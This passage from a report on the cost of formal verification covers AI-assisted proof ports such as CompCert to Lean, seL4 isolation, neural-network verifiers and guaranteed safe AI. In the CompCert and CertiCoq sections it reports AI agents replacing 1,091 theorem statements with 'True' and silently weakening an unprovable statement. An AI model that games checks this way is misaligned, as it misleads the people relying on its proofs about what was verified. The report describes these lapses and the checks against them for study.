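| The choice of new names makes no difference | 1,914 | 141 | 74 | 13 |
| The executable pass matches its definition | 864 | 132 | 153 | 15 |
| Theorems about whole programs | 250 | 28 | 112 | 6 |

The number of runs per thousand lines did not rise steadily with proof length. A power law fitted to the four parts has an exponent of about 0.9, so the number of runs was roughly proportional to proof length. Four parts of one proof are far too few to establish a general law, and they differ in more than length. The third part was conceptually the simplest, but it needed the most runs per line because the system copied the corresponding human proof and then repaired the errors one by one.

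### Porting CompCert to Lean

The largest port so far is of CompCert, the verified C compiler whose original development took several person-years. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert directing many AI agents moved the compiler's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents ran first on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra.

The team divided the compiler into 166 units and worked in this order:

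1. Agents tested solutions for features that Rocq and Lean handle differently, such as floating-point numbers.
2. Agents translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later.
3. Other agents compared the translations with the Rocq originals, and agents repaired the errors they found.
4. Agents wrote the proofs in parallel, with the statements now fixed.
5. The expert guided further agent sessions on whatever remained.

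Of the 4,908 proof obligations, 170 were complete when step 4 began. The automatic stage completed 4,267 more, and the guided sessions finished the last 471. The result is a theorem that compiled x86-64 assembly behaves as the C program allows. Its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The expert sent 1,071 messages, of which about 89% organised the work and 11% reviewed or discussed technical points. Only three messages proposed a technical solution. The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Most of these were repeated input, which providers charge less for. Wang and colleagues do not give a total price.

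Step 3 accounted for 59% of the tokens, more than twice the share of steps 4 and 5 together. The first audit had found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had replaced with "True", which has a one-line proof. An earlier check of the whole project had missed them because it did not load the translated files. The team went on to complete eleven broad rounds of review, although in retrospect the later ones found only local problems.

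Steps 4 and 5 used an average of about 4.8 million tokens for each of the 4,738 unfinished obligations. RAIN, using DeepSeek, averaged 3.05 million per lemma on separate lemmas from many projects. The comparison is loose because the models differed and the port had a Rocq proof to follow. Still, it suggests that proving a lemma in a large development need not take vastly more machine work than proving one in a smaller project. Keeping thousands of definitions and statements consistent took more of the port's work than the proofs did. The lemma trials avoided this work because people had already done it.

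A third of the 471 obligations left for guided work concerned basic facts about integers, near the bottom of the development, so the leftover obligations do not suggest a problem with size either. But the expert stopped the automatic stage while some work was still waiting, so agents may not have failed on all of them.

The Lean version has 391,963 lines, compared with 149,038 in Rocq, and the AI-written CertiCoq proof is 47% longer than its human template. This extra length partly offsets a lower cost per line. However, the xv6 proof became shorter when an agent ported it to Lean.

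### Finding new invariants

After the port, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active time to make the programs that CompCert produces run faster. The model had to keep the correctness theorem intact and received no further human input. It added three verified passes in Lean. Two of the passes share one proof, and both copy parts of a program so that later passes can simplify each copy.

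The third pass swaps neighbouring instructions that do not affect each other. After the first of the two steps, the original and new programs have executed different instructions, so their states differ. The AI system had to find a relation between the states that holds at this point, which no earlier proof supplied, and show that the states agree again after both instructions.

This is evidence that an AI system can discover invariants, within narrow limits. CompCert already had a suitable overall theorem, many verified passes to imitate and a design that is easy to extend. The same model added no new pass to the Rocq version in the same time, and two other models added none to either version. Each model had only one run per prover, so chance could explain much of the difference.

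The xv6 proof by Kaashoek and Zeldovich comes closer to verifying a new system, because its agents had to prove a whole kernel, but it covers only one system size. To test the exponent, researchers would need to have AI systems verify several versions of one system, each larger than the last, and record the machine work and human time for each. If they supplied the invariants in half the trials, they could also measure how much of the growth in effort comes from finding them.

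FM-Agent, another AI tool for verifying software, uses a language model to do the reasoning, and no proof checker rejects mistaken steps. Such a tool may find errors in systems too large for machine-checked proof, but it provides a different kind of assurance, so its cost per line of code is not comparable with that of a proof that Isabelle or Lean has accepted.

### Checking time

AI systems try many proofs that fail, and the prover has to check each attempt. If doubling a specification makes the proof four times as long, an AI system may need four times as many attempts. If every attempt also rechecks the whole proof, each check takes four times as long, and total checking time rises sixteenfold. AI could therefore raise the exponent at which computing time grows with specification size, even if the effort of writing each line of proof stays the same.

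Developers can avoid most rechecking by checking only what has changed. Aria checks only the file the agent just edited and stops any proof step that runs for more than five minutes. A change to a shared definition can still force the prover to recheck everything that depends on it.

Checking speed already affects what agents achieve. In the CompCert experiment, Astra completed 106 variants of the compiler with full proofs in Lean, or one every 14 minutes, and 40 in Rocq, or one every 36 minutes. It used a broadly similar number of tokens in each. Wang and colleagues note that finishing more variants gave the agent more chances to improve its optimisations.

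### Writing and reviewing specifications

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that proofs suit language models because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so an AI system can try again. He expected writing the right specification to become the difficult part.

The trials support the part about proofs, at least for lemmas and ports. They also show that AI systems make mistakes in specifications that a proof checker cannot detect. One example is the 1,091 statements that became "True". In another, Paraskevopoulou found that her system had quietly weakened a statement it could not prove. The statement was supposed to relate the number of steps a program takes before and after the pass, but the system removed that condition and filled the gap with a zero. She noticed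 only while working on the final theorem.

Errors that make a statement too strong are easier to catch than errors that make it too weak, because agents can still prove the weakened statement. During the CompCert port, agents failed to prove a theorem about floating-point numbers because the translation had lost two of its assumptions. They then proved a counterexample, and the team corrected the statement.

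When people have fixed the statement in advance, a simple program can check that the AI system hasn't changed it. RAIN compares the statement before and after each attempt and rejects any change, as well as new axioms and skipped proofs. This does not help if an AI system also writes the specification. For a port, reviewers can compare each statement with the original, and Wang and colleagues could also run both compilers on more than 18,000 programs and compare the results. A new system has no original to compare with, so somebody has to decide whether the specification describes what the system's users need. An expert can easily miss a gap, as happened with the sorting function.

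Reviewers can often check a proof by reading far fewer lines than it contains. For xv6, they need to read only the 4,627 lines of definitions behind the final theorem, plus the description of the processor. If an intermediate lemma has been weakened, the proof of the final theorem will usually fail and expose the problem, as happened in CertiCoq.

Human effort could therefore grow more slowly than proof size. Suppose reviewing a specification takes S units of human time and proving it used to take S². If AI cuts the human time for the proof to 0.01 × S², the amounts are as follows:

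| Specification size | Review | Proof before AI | Proof with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Up to a size of 100, review takes at least as much time as the proof, and total human effort appears to grow almost linearly. Beyond that, the proof again takes more time than review, unless AI systems also need less human guidance per line. If they eventually need none, human effort depends only on the specification. It could still grow faster than linearly, because a reviewer may have to consider how each new requirement interacts with the existing ones.

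### Maintenance

If AI systems make proofs easier to write, they should also make verified systems easier to change. The CompCert optimisation experiment is the closest to a maintenance trial. Astra changed 2,833 lines of the Lean version in its final result and restored the full correctness proof without help. The experiment covered one day of work on a system with a stable specification, whereas the changes to seL4 that took the most effort altered invariants across the whole kernel.

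The style of AI-written proofs may add to later repair work. Kan and colleagues describe one of their agent's first drafts as verbose and brittle. The draft handled every case separately, including a long series of identical one-word steps, while the human proof handled all the routine cases with one command. Adding or reordering cases would therefore break the draft more easily. To address this, Kan and colleagues had another agent shorten each proof, for up to two rounds, after Rocq had accepted it. In their example, the shortened proof was close to the human version in length and structure.

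## Extrapolation to very large systems and to AI systems

Cheaper proofs matter most for systems much larger than any that people have verified so far. The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. A system with ten million lines, half as many as Heiser gives for Linux, would be about 1,149 times as large. If effort grows as size to the power *p*, verifying it would take 11 × 1,149ᵖ person-years:

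| *p* | Person-years for ten million lines |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12,600 |
| 1.1 | 25,600 |
| 1.5 | 429,000 |
| 2 | 14.5 million |

With linear growth, about 1,260 people could do the work in ten years. With quadratic growth, it would take about 1.45 million people.

The linear figure assumes that the system consists of 1,149 unconnected kernels of seL4's size, while the quadratic figure assumes that features interact across all ten million lines as closely as they do inside a microkernel. A real system of that size is unlikely to fit either assumption, so neither figure is a forecast. Both figures are also based on a single project, with its particular prover, staff and type of theorem. Starting from the 20 person-years that include tools and libraries would raise both by a factor of 1.8.

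The figures differ by a factor of 1,149, the same as the ratio of the sizes, and would differ by the same factor if seL4 had taken 5 person-years or 50. An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of two. The comparison of six separate systems gave a range for the exponent from below 0 to above 2, which is too wide to show whether verifying ten million lines in one piece would be a very large engineering project or an impossible one.

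Even if proofs took no effort, somebody would still have to check the specification. At seL4's ratio of abstract specification to C code, ten million lines of code would need about 5.6 million lines of specification. Klein and colleagues accept that this might look worrying, and they recommend proving that the long specification has general properties that can be stated briefly, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality.

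Engineers can also avoid much of the work by leaving most of the system unverified behind a verified barrier or by generating proofs along with the code.

### Isolating unverified software

The best-known demonstration of a verified barrier used a helicopter. It was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to protect vehicles against cyber attacks. According to Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program*, researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, a "red team" of professional penetration testers had broken into the helicopter's original software so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or flown it anywhere.

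*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, describes the new design. The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the motors, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux. The engineers changed it in four steps:

1. They ran the whole program, including Linux, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step made nothing more secure by itself, but it prepared for the next one.
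2. They split the program across several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and gave the network driver a component of its own.
3. They rewrote the ground-station communication, the cryptography and the mission manager as components that run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in a virtual machine with Linux.
4. They analysed what an attacker in control of one component could do to the others.

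The security argument depends mainly on which components can communicate. On the quadcopter, for example, only the cryptography component holds the keys and can reach the driver that passes messages to the flight computer. If seL4 isolates the components and the cryptography component works correctly, no other software on the mission computer can send a command that the ground station has not authenticated, no matter how many errors the camera software contains.

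Keeping the components apart takes tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistake in setting them up could open an unintended path between components. A tool called CAmkES therefore generates the set-up from a description of the components and their connections, along with an Isabelle proof that the set-up allows only those connections.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under attack from malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The red team had all the code and documentation, and full control of the camera's virtual machine. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety. According to the seL4 project's website, hackers at the 2021 DEF CON convention also failed to take over the quadcopter.

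Klein and colleagues point out that a failed attack does not prove security, but the same red team had succeeded against the earlier versions. DARPA (2025) reports that the exercises also exposed weaknesses that the developers could then address.

Much of the system had no correctness proof:

- No theorem covers the security of the whole helicopter. The team linked its proofs about the kernel and the set-up to the security analysis by informal argument.
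- The engineers wrote the new communication, cryptography and mission components in Ivory, a language that prevents certain crashes and memory errors. Nobody proved that these components do what they should.
- The proofs about the generated communication code cover only one of the three types of connection.
- The proof about the program that sets up the components at start-up concerns a model of that program, not its code.
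- The network component is ordinary C code. An attacker who controls it can alter messages, but encryption prevents him from forging commands.
- The analysis assumes strong cryptography and excludes radio jamming. The proof of confidentiality for seL4 also excludes leaks through timing.

With this approach, verification effort depends on the size of the trusted part instead of the whole system. At seL4's average rate, verifying another 1,000 lines of trusted code would take about 1.3 person-years, whether the untrusted part has ten thousand lines or ten million. If the trusted code grew to 100,000 lines, verifying it would take 126 person-years with linear growth and about 1,450 with quadratic growth. According to the article, the approach has diminishing returns when security depends on too many trusted components or on very large ones, or when the connections change while the system runs.

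Isolation also guarantees less than a correctness proof for the whole system. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine can still send false data to the mission manager, so the mission manager must check everything it receives. Isolation protects the flight without ensuring that the camera works. If users need most of a ten-million-line system to be correct, isolating its parts replaces few of the proofs.

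### Generating code together with its proof

Cogent is a programming language that some of the same researchers developed for software such as file systems. A programmer writes functions that return new values instead of changing memory. The compiler translates them into C and produces an Isabelle proof that the C code behaves like the original functions. People can then prove further properties about those functions, which is easier than reasoning about C. Cogent's compiler produces a new proof for each program, unlike Everest's parser generator, which relied on one proof for many formats.

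Cogent can translate functions into efficient C because it has linear types, which require a program to use each reference to changeable memory exactly once. For example, a function that releases a block of memory uses up the reference to it. If the program uses the block again, or never releases it, the compiler reports an error. Two parts of a program therefore cannot hold references to the same changeable memory at the same time, so the C code can safely overwrite an old value with the new one.

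BilbyFs is a file system for flash memory written in Cogent, and two of its main operations have been proved correct. The proofs still needed invariants about the file system itself, such as that no link leads to a missing file. Unlike the seL4 proofs, they did not need invariants stating that objects in memory do not overlap or that pointers are valid, because Cogent's type system guarantees these facts.

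Klein and colleagues report about 0.69 person-months of effort per 100 lines of Cogent, compared with 1.65 per 100 lines of C in seL4. This is a 58% reduction, but they claim a reduction of only "about one third to a half". The BilbyFs proof is partial, and the remaining operations could require undiscovered invariants. Klein and colleagues doubt this but say only a complete proof would settle it.

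The comparison warrants caution for other reasons too. Klein and colleagues describe Cogent's error handling as unnecessarily verbose, and extra routine code lowers the effort per line. They also say that the restrictions of linear types are manageable for well-modularised file systems. A kernel whose parts are as interdependent as seL4's would be harder to write in Cogent, and possibly harder to verify per line.

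If the full reduction applied to a ten-million-line system, it would lower the linear estimate from 12,600 person-years to 5,300 and the quadratic estimate from 14.5 million to 6.1 million. Cogent might also lower the exponent, because it removes some of the invariants that every operation would otherwise have to preserve.

Because of these restrictions, programmers cannot use Cogent to write structures with shared pointers, such as the doubly linked queues in seL4's scheduler, and have to write them in C and verify them separately. The Cogent file systems generally ran within 10% to 20% of the speed of their C counterparts, but extra copying caused by the restrictions could make particular operations about ten times slower.

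### The software around an AI model

An AI system such as a chatbot consists of a neural network and the ordinary software that runs it. This software includes an operating system, compilers, the inference code that calculates the network's output, and access control, which determines who can use the model and what the model can reach. Programmers can specify all of these precisely. For example, they could specify that the inference code's output equals the result of certain formulas, within a stated rounding error.

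The evidence on scaling, uncertain as it is, applies to the software that runs AI models. A kernel for running AI models has the same kinds of invariants as any other kernel, and a compiler for inference code can consist of separately verified passes, as CakeML does.

The evidence on verification effort does not extend to neural networks themselves. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. A correctness proof for the inference code guarantees that the computer carries out this calculation faithfully, but not that the answers are true or harmless. The code may also be short even if the network has billions of parameters, so a scaling exponent measured in lines of code cannot be applied to the network's size.

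A neural network is hard to verify partly because training doesn't divide it into parts with intended purposes. Programmers divide software into functions, and a team can write a specification for each. A network has layers, but nobody designed the fifth layer to do a particular job that a proof about the sixth could assume. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty in compositional verification of systems with learned components, where some parts have no specifications. They point to research on automatically inferring how to divide such a system and what conditions should hold at the interfaces between its parts.

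The other obstacle is that most of the behaviour that matters has no agreed specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid some of these questions, but would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. Developers could instead forbid something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system that optimises for this substitute may satisfy it in ways that are still harmful.

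Isolation can help with some of these problems. Developers can put the model behind verified barriers as an unverified component, like the helicopter's camera software. Correct access control could stop the model from opening files or contacting other computers without permission. But users need the model's answers, and those answers can contain harmful advice even when every barrier works correctly.

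### What neural-network verifiers can prove

Automatic verifiers can check neural networks for properties that people can state precisely. A common property is local robustness. Given a picture and a small number *ε*, it requires the network to assign the same label to every picture whose colour values each differ from the original's by at most *ε*.

Many networks are built from neurons that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative result with 0. This last step is called ReLU. Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verifier can start by calculating a range for each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2, which isn't precise enough. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases:

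- If *x* is at least 0, the second neuron is 0 and the output is at most 1.
- If *x* is below 0, the first neuron is 0 and the output is again at most 1.

Splitting a proof by the sign of a neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 neurons whose signs are uncertain could lead to 2³⁰, or about a billion, cases. In this worst case, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more such neurons in the same time. Practical tools usually examine far fewer cases because they calculate tighter ranges for neuron values and drop a case as soon as they have proved it.

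Every known method for verifying neural networks takes exponential time on some networks. If *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) computes "*a* and *b*" and 1 − *a* computes "not *a*", so networks can represent any logical formula built from "and" and "not". Proving that such a network never outputs 1 for inputs of 0 and 1 amounts to proving that the formula is never true, and every known method for that takes exponential time on some formulas. This growth is in computing time, whereas the exponents for seL4 concern human effort.

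An annual competition shows what the tools can handle. The following examples come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | the drone remains stable within a given region |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | same label after small changes to a picture |
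| Predictors of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | predictions stay in range and change in the right direction |
| Generators of road pictures | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | the pictured vehicle is at about the requested distance |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | same label after changes to between one pixel and the whole picture |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. This 94% success rate applies to problems that people chose or adapted for the competition. The vision transformers, for instance, have only two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

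The competition is also growing more in variety than in maximum size. It had 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 30 in 2026, but the largest network in 2026, VGGNet-16, comes from a set first proposed in 2022. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Outside the competition, researchers are working on methods for verifying large GPT models, as in *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper that Ladner and colleagues cite.

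Verification effort depends on more than the number of parameters. Before one set of problems was proposed, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 robustness properties for each of six image classifiers. For every classifier, it settled some properties in under 10 seconds and left others unsolved after 1,000 seconds, even though the network and the permitted change were the same. The number of inputs that can vary also matters, which helps explain how the competition can include image generators with 68 million parameters and only five inputs.

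These tools provide less certainty than an interactive theorem prover. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Many also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

AI systems can help build verifiers. Two people had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second with 3,108 problems solved. This reduces the human effort needed to develop a tool but does not remove the exponential worst case.

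The properties are also much narrower than those people want from a chatbot. Local robustness requires only that the label stay the same under small changes to one picture, not that it be correct. A verifier may be able to cover a whole region of operation for a controller with six inputs, but for a language model, people would first have to define which conversations count as similar and which answers are acceptable.

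### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to obtain guarantees without fully understanding the network. Besides the AI itself, a guaranteed safe AI system has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

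In some versions, the verifier checks each output before it takes effect. A network of any size could then generate a program or a plan, and the verifier would need to analyse only that output. If the output is a program, this is ordinary software verification.

One application is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification could be a fixed list of forbidden sequences. Software can compare each order with the list, and a team can prove that the comparison is correct. If the specification instead forbids every sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen, the world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. An error in that description could make the guarantee worthless even if the proof is correct.

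Dalrymple and colleagues accept that proofs currently need a lot of specialised labour, even for relatively simple properties of software. They suggest several ways to make the approach scale:

- AI systems could write the proofs. To limit the risk, developers could train them only on mathematics and computer science and let them interact only with a theorem prover.
- Teams could divide the proof about a whole system into separate proofs about its components.
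- A guarantee could cover a limited period. At the end of it, the system would have to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.
- Once specifications and verification methods exist, developers could reuse them, so verifying each new AI system would cost less.

Each suggestion addresses part of the verification effort. The trials with AI-written proofs support the first, at least for known lemmas and ports. Dividing the proof helps only if the interfaces stay small. Reuse spreads a fixed amount of effort over many systems but does not limit how the remaining effort grows.

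A guarantee is more reliable if it only has to hold for a limited period. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a proved property holds in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000.

The harder scaling problem is the size of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require this model to cover all future effects of the AI system that are relevant to the specification. An AI system that can take more kinds of action needs a larger model, and the effects of those actions may interact. If each new action can affect every existing safety condition, the number of combinations grows quadratically, as it does for features and invariants in a kernel.

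One objection is that the world may be too complex for any sufficiently accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when knowledge is poor. The guarantee then stays valid, but it may be too weak to be useful. They also argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can plan reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But to cause harm, the AI system needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a safety guarantee has to cover every action the system might take. The system's world model may also be a neural network that nobody can inspect.

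Their last answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write such models, because regulators and other outsiders can then challenge the assumptions. But the resulting guarantees could still be too weak for general-purpose AI.

Similar doubts apply to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches also need a formal description of what an AI system should do, and that AI could help to write and criticise specifications. That help calls for caution, because AI systems in the proof trials sometimes weakened the statements they were supposed to prove. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware, so the proposal includes hardware with its own proofs, down to sensors and processors that detect tampering.

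Guaranteed safe AI is still mainly a research agenda. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue it. AI systems that write proofs have advanced furthest since 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues described an expert-level prover as something still to be built. Engineers have written world models by hand mostly for settings they know or control, such as aircraft controllers.

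Narrow applications are more feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and translating programs from C to Rust with a proof that their behaviour stays the same. Translation is especially suitable because the original program provides most of the specification. However, a faithful translation also preserves the original's mistakes, so developers have to state separately which security flaws the new program must not contain.
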